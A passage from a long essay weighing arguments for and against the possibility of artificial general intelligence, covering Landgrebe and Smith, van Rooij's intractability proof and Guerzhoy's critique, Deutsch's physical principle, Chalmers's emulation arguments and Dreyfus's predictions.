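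Landgrebe and Smith could answer that in real life somebody keeps adding new coins to the drawer. Their description of complex systems suggests this reply, since it includes evolution and the lack of a fixed range of states. Their argument would then depend on the claim that human affairs have too little lasting regularity for a machine to learn from. This is a much stronger claim than that human affairs are non-ergodic, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't support it. Much of what is new in the world still has a familiar structure. When a parliament rewrites its tax law, the right answers to tax questions change, and a program that had memorised the old answers would be useless. But the new law is written in the same language and still consists of definitions, exceptions and dates, so a program that had learned to read statutes could read it.

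### What follows from losing a guarantee

Even when the distribution does change, we can't infer from that alone how badly a machine will do. According to the theory, performance will carry over if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. It doesn't follow that performance won't carry over if the distributions differ, just as the lack of an engineer's certificate doesn't mean that a bridge will fall. The lack of a guarantee is still a reason for concern, and machine-learning systems often do get worse when their data change. How much worse depends on the system and the change, and people have to find that out by testing.

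Humans don't have this guarantee either. A doctor who trained in 1990 learned from a limited sample of patients and now sees new drugs and new diseases, with a brain that evolved to handle very different problems. She mostly copes, though no theorem guarantees that she will. Rapaport, the computer scientist who reviewed the book, makes this point about action in general. Landgrebe and Smith say that each AI system will have to cope with an environment full of complex systems, but Rapaport replies that people have to do so too, and they manage with incomplete knowledge. He asks whether humans have "some mysterious, vitalistic ability" that an AGI couldn't have.

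Landgrebe and Smith write that although nobody can model complex non-ergodic processes mathematically, the human brain can respond to them adequately "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. The definition is reasonable, but it makes their position harder to defend. The brain can cope with these processes only by using regularities in the world, so they need a reason why a machine could never use those regularities too. They might say that mathematics can't express the regularities the brain uses, or that these never appear in any data. That is possible, but non-ergodicity gives no reason to believe it.

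Near the end of the paper, they ask whether learning systems could acquire models that stay reliable while the distribution keeps shifting. This is the right question for their argument, and they "remain confident" that the answer is no. They also predict that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of words or symbols that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this prediction is already false, because almost any long paragraph typed into a chatbot is a new sequence, and the chatbot usually gives a relevant answer. They presumably mean material that is new in some deeper way, but then they need a measure of how new it must be. Without one, a defender can always say that a machine's latest success was on material too similar to what it had seen.

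### Whether a program has to copy the brain

The book's argument has a separate weakness in its second step, the claim that emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only way to engineer intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith say that they examine and reject the alternatives elsewhere in the book. Rapaport doesn't find the claim convincing. He says that most AI researchers want to reproduce what the brain's cognitive functions achieve, by whatever means. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers. There is also no generic human brain, so an exact emulation would have to copy a particular person's, but AGI only has to fall somewhere within the wide range of human ability.

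Machines can acquire some of the products of a complex system without anybody having a predictive model of the system. The designers of LLMs, for example, didn't start from a model of how the brain produces sentences. They trained a large network to predict text, and its answers to questions are often useful. Landgrebe and Smith would call this a partial model of a complex system, and they could fairly say that it leaves out a great deal. Even so, one has to argue case by case about which products machines can't acquire.

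The third step requires the model to predict the system's behaviour, and Rapaport asks why AGI should need that. A weather forecast goes wrong after a week or two because tiny errors in the starting measurements keep growing. Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that an approximate model of any complex system must fail in a similar way, because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". This would be a serious objection to a program meant to predict what a particular solicitor will write next Tuesday, but a program that replaces the solicitor doesn't have to predict her. Two competent solicitors given the same instructions will produce different contracts, and either may do. Similarly, a weather model that can't predict next March's storms can still generate realistic March storms.

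Rapaport thinks that Landgrebe and Smith set the standard too high throughout. They want an AGI to make accurate predictions, and they ask self-driving cars for reliability that only a mathematical proof could provide. Human drivers have no such proof. Rapaport would judge the cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if some of their accidents are of kinds that people don't have. The book also predicts that talking machines will fail, for example by answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question or by missing a pun. Rapaport replies that people under pressure fail in these ways too, and that a machine that missed puns might still rule the world.

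He goes further and argues that an incomplete model may be better than a complete one. Every model leaves out most of what it describes, and people who ignored nothing would have too much to take in to ever act. A balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas in the balloon would fly it worse than one who thought about temperature and pressure. On this view, a machine will never have a complete model of the world, as Landgrebe and Smith claim, but they are wrong to treat this as a defect.

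### Practical and logical impossibility

Rapaport's charge that the book shows only a practical impossibility also applies to its comparisons. Landgrebe and Smith liken AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would break well-established laws, and no established law rules out a machine that thinks as well as a person. Landgrebe and Smith also cite the proof that no program can always determine whether another will stop. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Rapaport finds no similar derivation in their book.

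Landgrebe and Smith argue that any better way of modelling complex systems would have to be a greater discovery than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. They add that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg considered such an advance impossible, and that nobody today has even a proposal for one. These are decent reasons not to expect the discovery soon, but weak reasons to think it will never happen, because hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined the calculus either, as Rapaport points out. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith say there are three types of mathematical logic that a computer can handle, and he lists three more. One of them is relevance logic, which researchers at the university where he and Smith both taught had used in AI for some forty years. The omission is small, but it matters because their argument depends on having considered every possibility.

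In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe their claim as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, which leaves this dispute about where it was. Such an obstacle might last forever, but a forecaster can estimate the probability that it will, because that depends on what mathematicians and engineers think of next.

None of this depends on a high opinion of current AI. In the same review, published in 2024, Rapaport said that programs like ChatGPT didn't really understand anything and lacked a real ability to remember, reason and plan. He thought AGI would need other methods too, perhaps including older kinds of program that represent common sense in explicit symbols. He compared Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. That person is right about the length of ladders but wrong that there is no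 other way, since rockets can reach the moon.

### New uses for a coffee mug

The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman base their argument on the observation that organisms constantly find new uses for things. Psychologists call the actions that an object makes possible for a creature the object's affordances. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug. A person can fill it and drink from it, a mouse can hide behind it, and an insect can land on it. A person can also use it to trap a spider, draw a circle, hold pencils or keep a window open, and the list has no obvious end.

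In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that the possible uses of an object cannot all be listed in advance, so no algorithm can deal with them. In their view, only organisms can take advantage of new affordances, the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer. They conclude that true AGI is not achievable "in the current algorithmic frame of AI research", which leaves open the possibility of AGI in a machine built on some other principle.

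It is doubtful that the lack of a complete list of uses implies the lack of an algorithm for finding them. Nobody can write out all the prime numbers, but a short program can test any number you give it. A program that looks for uses of a mug doesn't need a complete list either. It needs a way to propose a use and a way to check whether it would work, for example by reasoning from the mug's shape, weight and material, or by trying it out. Roli and colleagues could reply that the test for prime numbers is fixed, whereas what counts as a use depends on what a creature wants, and there is no fixed list of wants either. This is true of a creature that chooses its own projects, but if someone asks a machine to keep the window open, the test is whether the window stays open.

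Work in robotics gives this reply some support. *Building an Affordances Map With Interactive Perception* describes an approach for places that engineers can't fully anticipate, in which a robot explores its surroundings and builds its own map of what it can do there. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a design for a robot that would learn from experience to recognise and exploit affordances much as people do, and includes a picture of a macaque using a rock as a hammer. The second paper's design is only a proposal, and in both cases people choose the robot's body and sensors. A defender of Roli and colleagues could say that the robot is only searching a space that people laid out. But evolution shaped the macaque's body and senses, and we still credit the macaque with discovering that a rock can be used as a hammer.

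The same work bears on Landgrebe and Smith's claim that much human intelligence operates unconsciously, and that no relevant training data for it could ever exist. People can't write down how they do practical things such as keeping their balance or catching a falling glass, but a robot that practises them makes its own training data.

Jaeger has since argued, in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), that organisms can set their own goals because they continually build and repair themselves, and that algorithms can't do so because they lack this self-maintenance. Seth also appeals to self-maintenance, but to explain experience rather than agency. Jaeger may be right that a program has no goals of its own in this sense. That wouldn't prevent it from doing any work that people set it, though, and the capability definition requires no more than that.

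One of Jaeger's claims comes close to naming a task. The notes to his July interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), describe the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Choosing a good research question is cognitive work, and a machine that couldn't do it would fall short of AGI. But people also judge relevance on behalf of others. A solicitor going through a box of documents has to judge what is relevant to her client's case, and she can do this well without sharing any of her client's aims. So even if only living things have aims of their own, a machine might learn to judge what is relevant to someone else's aims.

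Some critics have dismissed the argument altogether. In a LessWrong discussion titled *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one commenter responded to the claim that nothing an AI system does arises from the history of its own internal organisation. The commenter said the claim seemed to be about memory, which LLMs have both in the gigabytes of numbers stored through training and in the long conversations they can keep in context. This is a good answer if the claim was only about memory. Jaeger's point about self-building is different, since an LLM's stored numbers record its past but don't repair its hardware. He and his co-authors would still have to show that some cognitive task requires a system that repairs itself.

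### Learning human behaviour from examples

Landgrebe and Smith accept that a large enough neural network could represent an enormous range of functions, but object that this doesn't show how to find the right one. A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists led by Iris van Rooij claims to have proved that finding it is hopeless (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). They assume, in AI's favour, that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that a program that behaves like a person exists. They then ask how long it would take to find one by learning from data.

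They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia who has perfect conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations $s$ and of how people behave in them, with no errors in the data. She can use any machine-learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She has a limit $K$ on the length of her program, which stands for the memory she can afford. The examples come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which here means how often each situation arises and what people do in it. Let $p$ be the probability that an algorithm $A$ does something a human might do in a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. Her task is to find an $A$ for which

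$$p - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

In this formula, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation $s$, and $n$ measures how much information it takes to describe a situation. The fraction is the chance of behaving suitably by picking at random. The term $\epsilon(n)$ is a small margin that may shrink, but not too quickly, as situations get more complicated. So the algorithm only has to do slightly better than random choice, and Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time.

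Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable, specifically NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. "Fast" refers to how the work grows as $n$ grows. An intractable problem may be manageable for small cases, but large ones would take more time or data than anyone could ever have.

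The proof goes by way of a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples, each consisting of a string of $n$ ones and zeros followed by a single digit, and you know that one of two things is true. Either some short, quick program predicts the final digit perfectly, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart. The argument then runs:

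1. Suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give M its examples, treating each string as a situation and each final digit as a behaviour.
3. Do this several times, and test each algorithm that M produces on new examples.
4. If the best one clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. Otherwise none does.
5. M has now solved the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out.
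6. So there is no such method M.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems produced in the near future will be at best "decoys", which will be wrong in exponentially many situations however good they look. They don't deny that an AI like a human mind is possible in principle, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They think there is only an astronomically small chance that anything built in the next few decades will be like a human mind.

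### What the proof assumes about data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof goes wrong at the second step because it uses $\mathcal{D}$ in two senses. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. M was supposed to learn from examples of what people do. It doesn't follow that M would also work on the strings in Hirahara's puzzle, which might come from a code designed to look random.

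The appendix to the paper repairs the second step by stipulating that M works on every distribution, and the proof then goes through. But this turns AI-by-Learning into the problem of learning any quickly computable rule from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some such rules can't be learned. Building AGI doesn't require a method that learns them all.

Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs, each labelled with what it shows. If one replaces "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", every step of the proof applies as before, and the conclusion is that no machine can tractably learn to label these photographs. However, a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. In case ImageNet really is intractable and the 2012 result was luck, he adds the task of telling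 dark pictures from bright ones, to which the proof applies equally well.

Photographs are learnable because they have structure. Neighbouring points tend to have similar colours, and small shapes make up larger ones. The 2012 network had what researchers call an inductive bias, a design that suited this structure. Human behaviour is highly structured too. Anyone predicting a person's next move at chess can ignore illegal moves, and anyone predicting what she will say can ignore most strings of letters. Neerlandistiek (2024), a website for Dutch language studies, reported on a talk by van Rooij and described the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". AI builders make such assumptions all the time, and Guerzhoy thinks any corrected proof would have to show that no such assumptions could make human behaviour learnable.

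He compares the mistake to assuming that a particular logic puzzle is hard because there is no known fast way to solve every puzzle of its kind. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of "true" and "false" for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. If each clause has only two terms, a computer can solve it quickly. Similarly, the existence of unlearnable distributions doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

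A defender might say that it must be, because people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, including encryption algorithms. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out *any* algorithm, and he doesn't consider encryption a natural test. If somebody encrypts messages with a secret random key, no learner can predict the result. But a human colleague couldn't predict it either, and a machine with the key could encrypt the messages itself.

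The low standard set for Dr Ingenia gives another reason to doubt the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues require only slightly better performance than random choice, to make their result stronger, and they say that existing systems fail to achieve it. But a random string of a few hundred letters would almost never be a sensible answer to a question, and chatbots answer sensibly most of the time, so they easily meet the standard in the situations people have tried. No finite set of successes could refute the theorem, because it is about what happens as situations become more complicated without limit. However, people never face unlimited complication, and AGI would only have to handle situations about as complicated as those people handle.

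Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues, who set out to attack the claim that AGI is inevitable, among others, that nobody has proved this claim. They argue that calling AGI inevitable requires a method that provably finds it in a realistic time. That seems right, but a company that expects to succeed, or a forecaster who thinks it has a 50% chance, isn't claiming to have such a proof.

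Even a corrected theorem would be about machines that behave like people. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" cognition as though the two went together, and in their formula a behaviour is suitable if a human might show it. But a chess program can play very well while imitating people badly, because it makes moves no human would consider. It can also improve by playing against itself, without examples of human play, so a limit on what machines can learn from such examples wouldn't apply to it.

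## The case that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle

People already have general intelligence, and the simplest argument that AGI is possible starts from that fact:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. People have general intelligence because of what their brains do.
3. So a physical system can have general intelligence.

*Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, adds the usual next step, that if a brain can produce general intelligence, it seems natural that a machine could too.

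Thomists such as Feser deny that the brain does the thinking, so this argument won't persuade them. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and can accept the premises, as can Penrose, who thinks the brain relies on non-computable physics. But the argument doesn't show that anyone could make such a system other than by reproduction. Nor does it show that the system could be software, since stomachs are also physical systems and no program has ever digested food.

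A simulated stomach does not digest any food, but if a simulation of thinking produced the same contract or proof that a person would, it would have done the cognitive work. The stronger argument for AGI therefore has to show that a computer could reproduce the way a brain responds to its inputs.

### The Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis does not guarantee that artificial general intelligence is possible, though many people think it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that the thesis concerns "effective" methods. An effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, gives the desired result in a finite number of steps, and requires no insight or ingenuity. A person could in principle carry it out with only pencil and paper, as with long division. When Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed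 the thesis in the 1930s, thousands of people did such calculations for a living and had the job title "computer". The thesis is that a Turing machine can do whatever one of these people could do by rote.

The Church–Turing thesis leaves open whether everything in a brain follows the kind of step-by-step method it covers. You could accept the thesis and still think that no Turing machine could reproduce a thunderstorm or what happens when a chemist has a new idea. The encyclopedia describes some claims now called the Church–Turing thesis as "at best very distant relatives" of the original.

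### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed one of these relatives, a principle about physics, in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. According to this principle, a single universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Such systems include any object people could experiment on. A computer works by finite means if it proceeds in steps, each step involves only a limited part of the machine, and somebody could write down the rule for each step in full.

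"Perfectly simulate" also has an exact meaning. A computer $M$ perfectly simulates a system $S$ if some program makes $M$ a black box that no experiment could tell from $S$. For every way of preparing the input and every measurement of the output,

$$P_M(\text{result} \mid \text{input, measurement}) = P_S(\text{result} \mid \text{input, measurement})$$

A perfect simulation of a die needn't repeat the throws that a real die made last Tuesday, but it must give the same odds.

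An ordinary Turing machine can't meet this standard if classical physics is true. A classical object can be in a continuous range of states, and there are more of these than there are finite inputs to give the machine. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. He proved that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means one with a limited number of distinguishable states. To suggest that real objects are like this, he cited a result from the physics of black holes, on which the number of distinguishable states of anything inside a surface of area $A$ is at most

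$$N(A) = \exp\left(\frac{Ac^3}{4\hbar G}\right)$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $G$ is the gravitational constant. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, which would hold a brain, the exponent is about $10^{68}$. The limit is absurdly large but finite.

AGI doesn't require a perfect simulation or a quantum computer. *Quantum gravity computers*, a paper on the theory of computation, notes that a classical computer can simulate any quantum system of this finite kind to any desired accuracy, though this may take an enormous amount of time.

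Deutsch later applied the idea to AGI. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that "AGI must be possible", because a program with enough time and memory could emulate in arbitrarily fine detail whatever the laws of physics make objects do. He was answering Searle, among others. Searle had pointed out that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems, and he suspected that the computer was just the latest metaphor. Deutsch's argument doesn't depend on that metaphor, because a computer can simulate things that aren't computers, such as the weather. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, draw the same distinction for the universe. They reject the idea that it is a computer but say that it may be computable.

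The argument is only as secure as the principle. A LessWrong post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes Deutsch's claim that universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. In his more cautious 1985 paper, he proved only that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. He wrote that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists better understand the universe, although what little they knew seemed to support it. He compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. Penrose hopes to find a theory that contradicts Deutsch's principle.

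Robin Gandy tried to reach a similar conclusion from much more general assumptions. He considered machines made of separate parts that behave deterministically, and assumed only that the parts can't be indefinitely small and that no signal travels faster than light. He argued that a Turing machine can compute anything such a machine can. Copeland and colleagues don't think his argument works, and regard both his claim and Penrose's as open empirical hypotheses.

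Deutsch's argument therefore rests on a well-supported conjecture about physics. It also concerns only a system's outputs. Deutsch thinks that AGI programs would be people with rights, but this doesn't follow from his principle, and Searle could accept the principle while denying that the simulation understood anything. So the argument supports the possibility of AGI under the capability definition, but doesn't settle whether AGI is possible under the mental definition.

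### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers doesn't ask for anything as exact as a perfect simulation. By "emulation" he means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. His 2010 paper argues as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
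4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

A machine here is any complex system whose parts and their interactions follow laws, as those of every other organ appear to do. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using an ability they have, such as a war or a decision not to pursue the technology.

Several critics answered that a simulated brain would lack something essential, such as a body or a culture. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers said that engineers could put the emulation in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings too. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that designing a superhuman mind would require a complete theory of psychology. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain by brute force, then work out the theory by experimenting on the emulation.

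The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could emulate something as complex as a brain in the time Chalmers allowed. Chalmers guessed that simulating nerve cells and their connections very well might take until the end of the century. He added a second century for the remaining internal structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" weren't science. If they are far too optimistic, AGI may not arrive "before long", but it is still possible in principle.

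Selmer Bringsjord objected that people belong to a higher computational class than any Turing machine, so software could never match them. Chalmers saw little reason to believe this, and added that if natural processes do give people powers beyond any Turing machine's, engineers might exploit the same processes. As with Penrose's view, though, the result wouldn't be ordinary software, so anyone who defends AGI as software has to deny that people have these powers.

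Chalmers's other argument is about evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce it too (before long).
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Evolution has no foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to produce intelligence faster than it did. But evolution may have been very lucky. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion. Anyone who wonders how hard it was will be living on such a planet, so the fact that it happened here is poor evidence that it was easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pressed this objection, and Chalmers, though he thought there were good replies, gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role afterwards. The objection is a good one against claims that intelligence is easy to produce, but it doesn't count against the possibility of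 producing it, because even one lucky success shows that it can be done.

### Why a dualist can accept AGI

Chalmers makes these arguments even though he rejects physicalism about consciousness. His kind of dualism treats experience as a further fact and leaves physics to explain behaviour, so a machine that reproduced all the relevant processing in a brain would say and do the same things, whether or not it felt anything. (Chalmers also thinks that a machine with the right internal organisation would in fact have experiences, but his case for AGI doesn't depend on this.)

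Dualism threatens AGI only in its stronger, Cartesian form, on which something non-physical changes what the brain does. Chalmers finds little evidence for this view, and little reason to think that a machine couldn't reproduce any effects consciousness may have. But he doesn't regard the question as entirely settled. If such non-physical processes exist and nobody can emulate or create them, human-level AI may be impossible.

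### Landgrebe and Smith's answers

In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith gave three answers to the argument from Deutsch's principle:

- The principle is a conjecture, and modern physics doesn't support it, because physicists have only very incomplete models of nature.
- Simulating a brain requires a description of it and its starting state, and nobody can obtain these.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. It wouldn't be a predictive model of an open environment.

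They are right that the principle is a conjecture, and Deutsch's 1985 paper presents it as one, so nobody has proved AGI possible by this route. But an unproved principle may still be true, and to conclude that AGI is impossible they would need this one to be false of brains. They don't claim that it is, and they write that they don't consider the dynamics of a complex system "uncomputable once known". The gaps in physicists' models also reflect what physicists don't know, which doesn't show that the systems themselves are uncomputable. The motions of the planets were computable long before anyone had the equations.

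Their point about the description of the brain is much better. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time $t$ according to

$$U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}$$

where $H$, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions of all the particles. To use this equation for a brain, Landgrebe and Smith say, one would have to specify $H$ and the initial quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They could have put it more strongly. Quantum theory doesn't allow anyone to measure the complete unknown state of a single object, so no improvement in instruments would deliver an exact copy of a particular person's brain.

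AGI doesn't require an exact copy of a brain's quantum state. A solicitor's brain is in a different quantum state after a cup of tea, and she can still draft a lease. She could do so in any of a vast number of states, so her work can't depend on the exact one. Chalmers's kind of emulation might need only a good description of her cells and how they connect, though even that may be too hard to obtain.

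The demand for a description also applies only to copying a brain. Deutsch's principle is that a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone could write it down by studying a brain. Evolution produced brains without a description of one, and engineers train neural networks without first specifying the finished network. Landgrebe and Smith argue separately against achieving general intelligence through learning, based on the nature of complex systems, but the difficulty of measuring $10^{26}$ particles doesn't strengthen those arguments.

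A perfect simulation, in Deutsch's sense, has to match the original's responses to every possible input, including inputs the original never received. If you asked the simulated solicitor about a law passed yesterday, she would read it and respond as the real one might. The answer about a single trajectory therefore applies to a recording of a brain, but not to a simulation in Deutsch's sense. His result also doesn't require the brain to be sealed off from the world. The equation above describes a closed system, but he argued that no real system can be completely isolated, and his proof allows for systems that exchange heat with their surroundings.

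Like the real solicitor, the simulated one couldn't predict the stock market or next spring's weather, but the capability definition doesn't require abilities that people lack. An exact simulation of a brain would also respond to non-ergodic processes as well as the brain does, which is the ability that Landgrebe and Smith call intelligence and say machines can't have. They can deny that anyone will ever build such a simulation, but if they accept that one could exist, they can't consistently deny that it would have this ability. One solicitor isn't a general intelligence in Davidson's sense, because she can't do everyone else's job, but a collection of such simulations, based on people in many professions, could come close.

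### What happens to the word "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith go on to say that their position is compatible with brains being simulable in principle, because they claim only that nobody will obtain the models in practice. This concession leaves them with a much weaker claim than the one in their abstract, that AGI is "mathematically impossible". Lindemann's result about π implies that there is no way, even in principle, to square the circle with compass and straightedge, whereas Landgrebe and Smith now allow that a program for a brain exists in principle and deny only that anyone can obtain it.

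They also write that computers cannot capture the behaviour of complex systems. The two statements are consistent only if "cannot" means that people will never find a suitable model. Finding one would still be impossible in principle if some law prevented it, as the laws of quantum theory prevent people from reading off a brain's exact state. But no known law prevents people from finding a capable program through training, through trial and error or by copying a brain less exactly. This leaves the claim that finding one is impossible in practice, and a confident prediction that it always will be. The prediction may be right, but a new method could prove it wrong.

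Supporters of AGI can also read too much into the word "possible". Landgrebe and Smith are right to object when someone cites Deutsch's principle as a reason to expect AGI.

### Cost, time and method

Simulating a physical system on a computer could take more time and memory than the universe contains. The obvious way to simulate $n$ two-state quantum particles on an ordinary computer is to store $2^n$ numbers. For 300 particles that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some methods use much less memory, but in general they still take exponential time. The physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *Quantized* that such a simulation will often take an ordinary computer so long that it "may as well be impossible".

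The argument from Deutsch's principle doesn't establish that AGI is possible under Davidson's definition, which requires AGI to cost no more than a human worker. The argument shows that software could do the same work as a brain, but not how much time or money it would need. A program that took a billion years to draft a lease would be consistent with the principle but wouldn't meet the definition. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a physical system can be generally intelligent while using little power, but the brain isn't software and so doesn't show that software could do the same work cheaply enough.

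A defender of AGI also has to argue that the brain's useful work doesn't depend on quantum effects that are hard to simulate. This is quite likely. Deutsch wrote that he and most researchers in quantum computation doubt that quantum computing explains what is special about human brains. If they are right, a simulation could ignore most of what the particles do and model larger structures such as cells, which should take vastly less computing. But how much detail the simulation would need is a question for neuroscience.

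The case for possibility also doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In his 2012 essay, Deutsch claimed that the field had made no progress towards AGI in sixty years. Both were writing before large language models. Deutsch separated possibility from timing in a talk summarised in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks*. The points discussed included that AGI is inevitable, that it is very hard, and that there is no sign that it is imminent.

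Chalmers thought that brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning might each produce AGI, and doubted only that people would write the program directly. Deutsch thinks that progress requires a better philosophical account of how people create explanations, and that a single idea may be all that is missing. His evidence is that people have this ability and apes don't, so the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The whole program could still be long, however, because those differences act on a brain whose basic design the two species share, and engineers building an AGI may have to supply that design too.

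Even with a workable method and enough money, people might not build AGI. Chalmers calls the things that could prevent it "defeaters", and they include disasters, lack of interest and active prevention. A nuclear war could destroy the industry needed to build AGI, or people could decide that AGI would be bad and stop the research.

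## What the record of AI capability shows about claims of "never"

Some people who think AGI is impossible have named things they say computers will never do, and a few of these claims are now old enough to check. The best known come from Hubert Dreyfus. In the 1960s, while he was teaching philosophy at MIT, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him to assess its AI research, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. According to Brey (2001), Newell and Simon objected to his report, but RAND released it anyway.

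### Dreyfus on rules and bodies

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the field's results with its promises. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. Eight years later, Dreyfus wrote, no program could play even amateur chess, and Newell and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, with poor results. In each area he reviewed, Dreyfus found that an impressive early success had led to bold claims, and that unexpected difficulties had followed.

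The programs Dreyfus was writing about followed hand-written rules for handling symbols. He thought such rules could never cover ordinary situations, because nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every possibility like these would never finish, and one that ignored them all would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. People keep these possibilities at the edge of their attention without going through them. Language raises a similar problem. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists partly of other words, so a program that can't settle one word's meaning until it has settled all the others can never begin.

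Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced this human ability to the body. He argued that people already have the bodily skills to get around, so the world they meet makes sense to them without their having to take in isolated facts and work out which ones are important. A cook carrying a hot pan across a crowded kitchen steps around the dog without first listing what is on the floor. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger wrote in the book's preface that for Dreyfus digital computers are limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body". Dreyfus's "never" applied to digital computers, and he saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent with a body if they used parts sufficiently like human ones.

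In 1965 he had also sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and predicted how far digital computers would get with each, so his claims are easier to check than those of most critics.

| Kind of activity | Examples Dreyfus gave | What he expected of digital computers | What they have done since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Success | Success |
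| Everyday activity without fixed rules | Riddles, translation that depends on context, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Failure | All three, with some mistakes |
| Simple formal systems | Draughts, easy logic | Success | Success |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, harder mathematical proofs | A little success | Victories over the best human players at chess and go, and new proofs |

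Dreyfus's biggest mistake is in the second row, which he called "totally intractable". Chatbots have no bodies, yet they handle ambiguous words and unstated context well enough for millions of people to use them every day. A defender of Dreyfus could say that chatbots still depend on human bodies, because they learned to do this from text that people with bodies wrote. That may be true, but it doesn't mean that a machine needs a body of its own to use language.

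### Chess

In 1965, Dreyfus wrote more carefully about the future of computer chess than people often remember. Chess has a finite number of positions, so in principle a computer could calculate the whole game, and Dreyfus called the difficulty of doing so "only a practical objection". Yet people often remember him as saying that computers would never play chess. The blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, goes further and reports that he thought a computer couldn't beat even a child.

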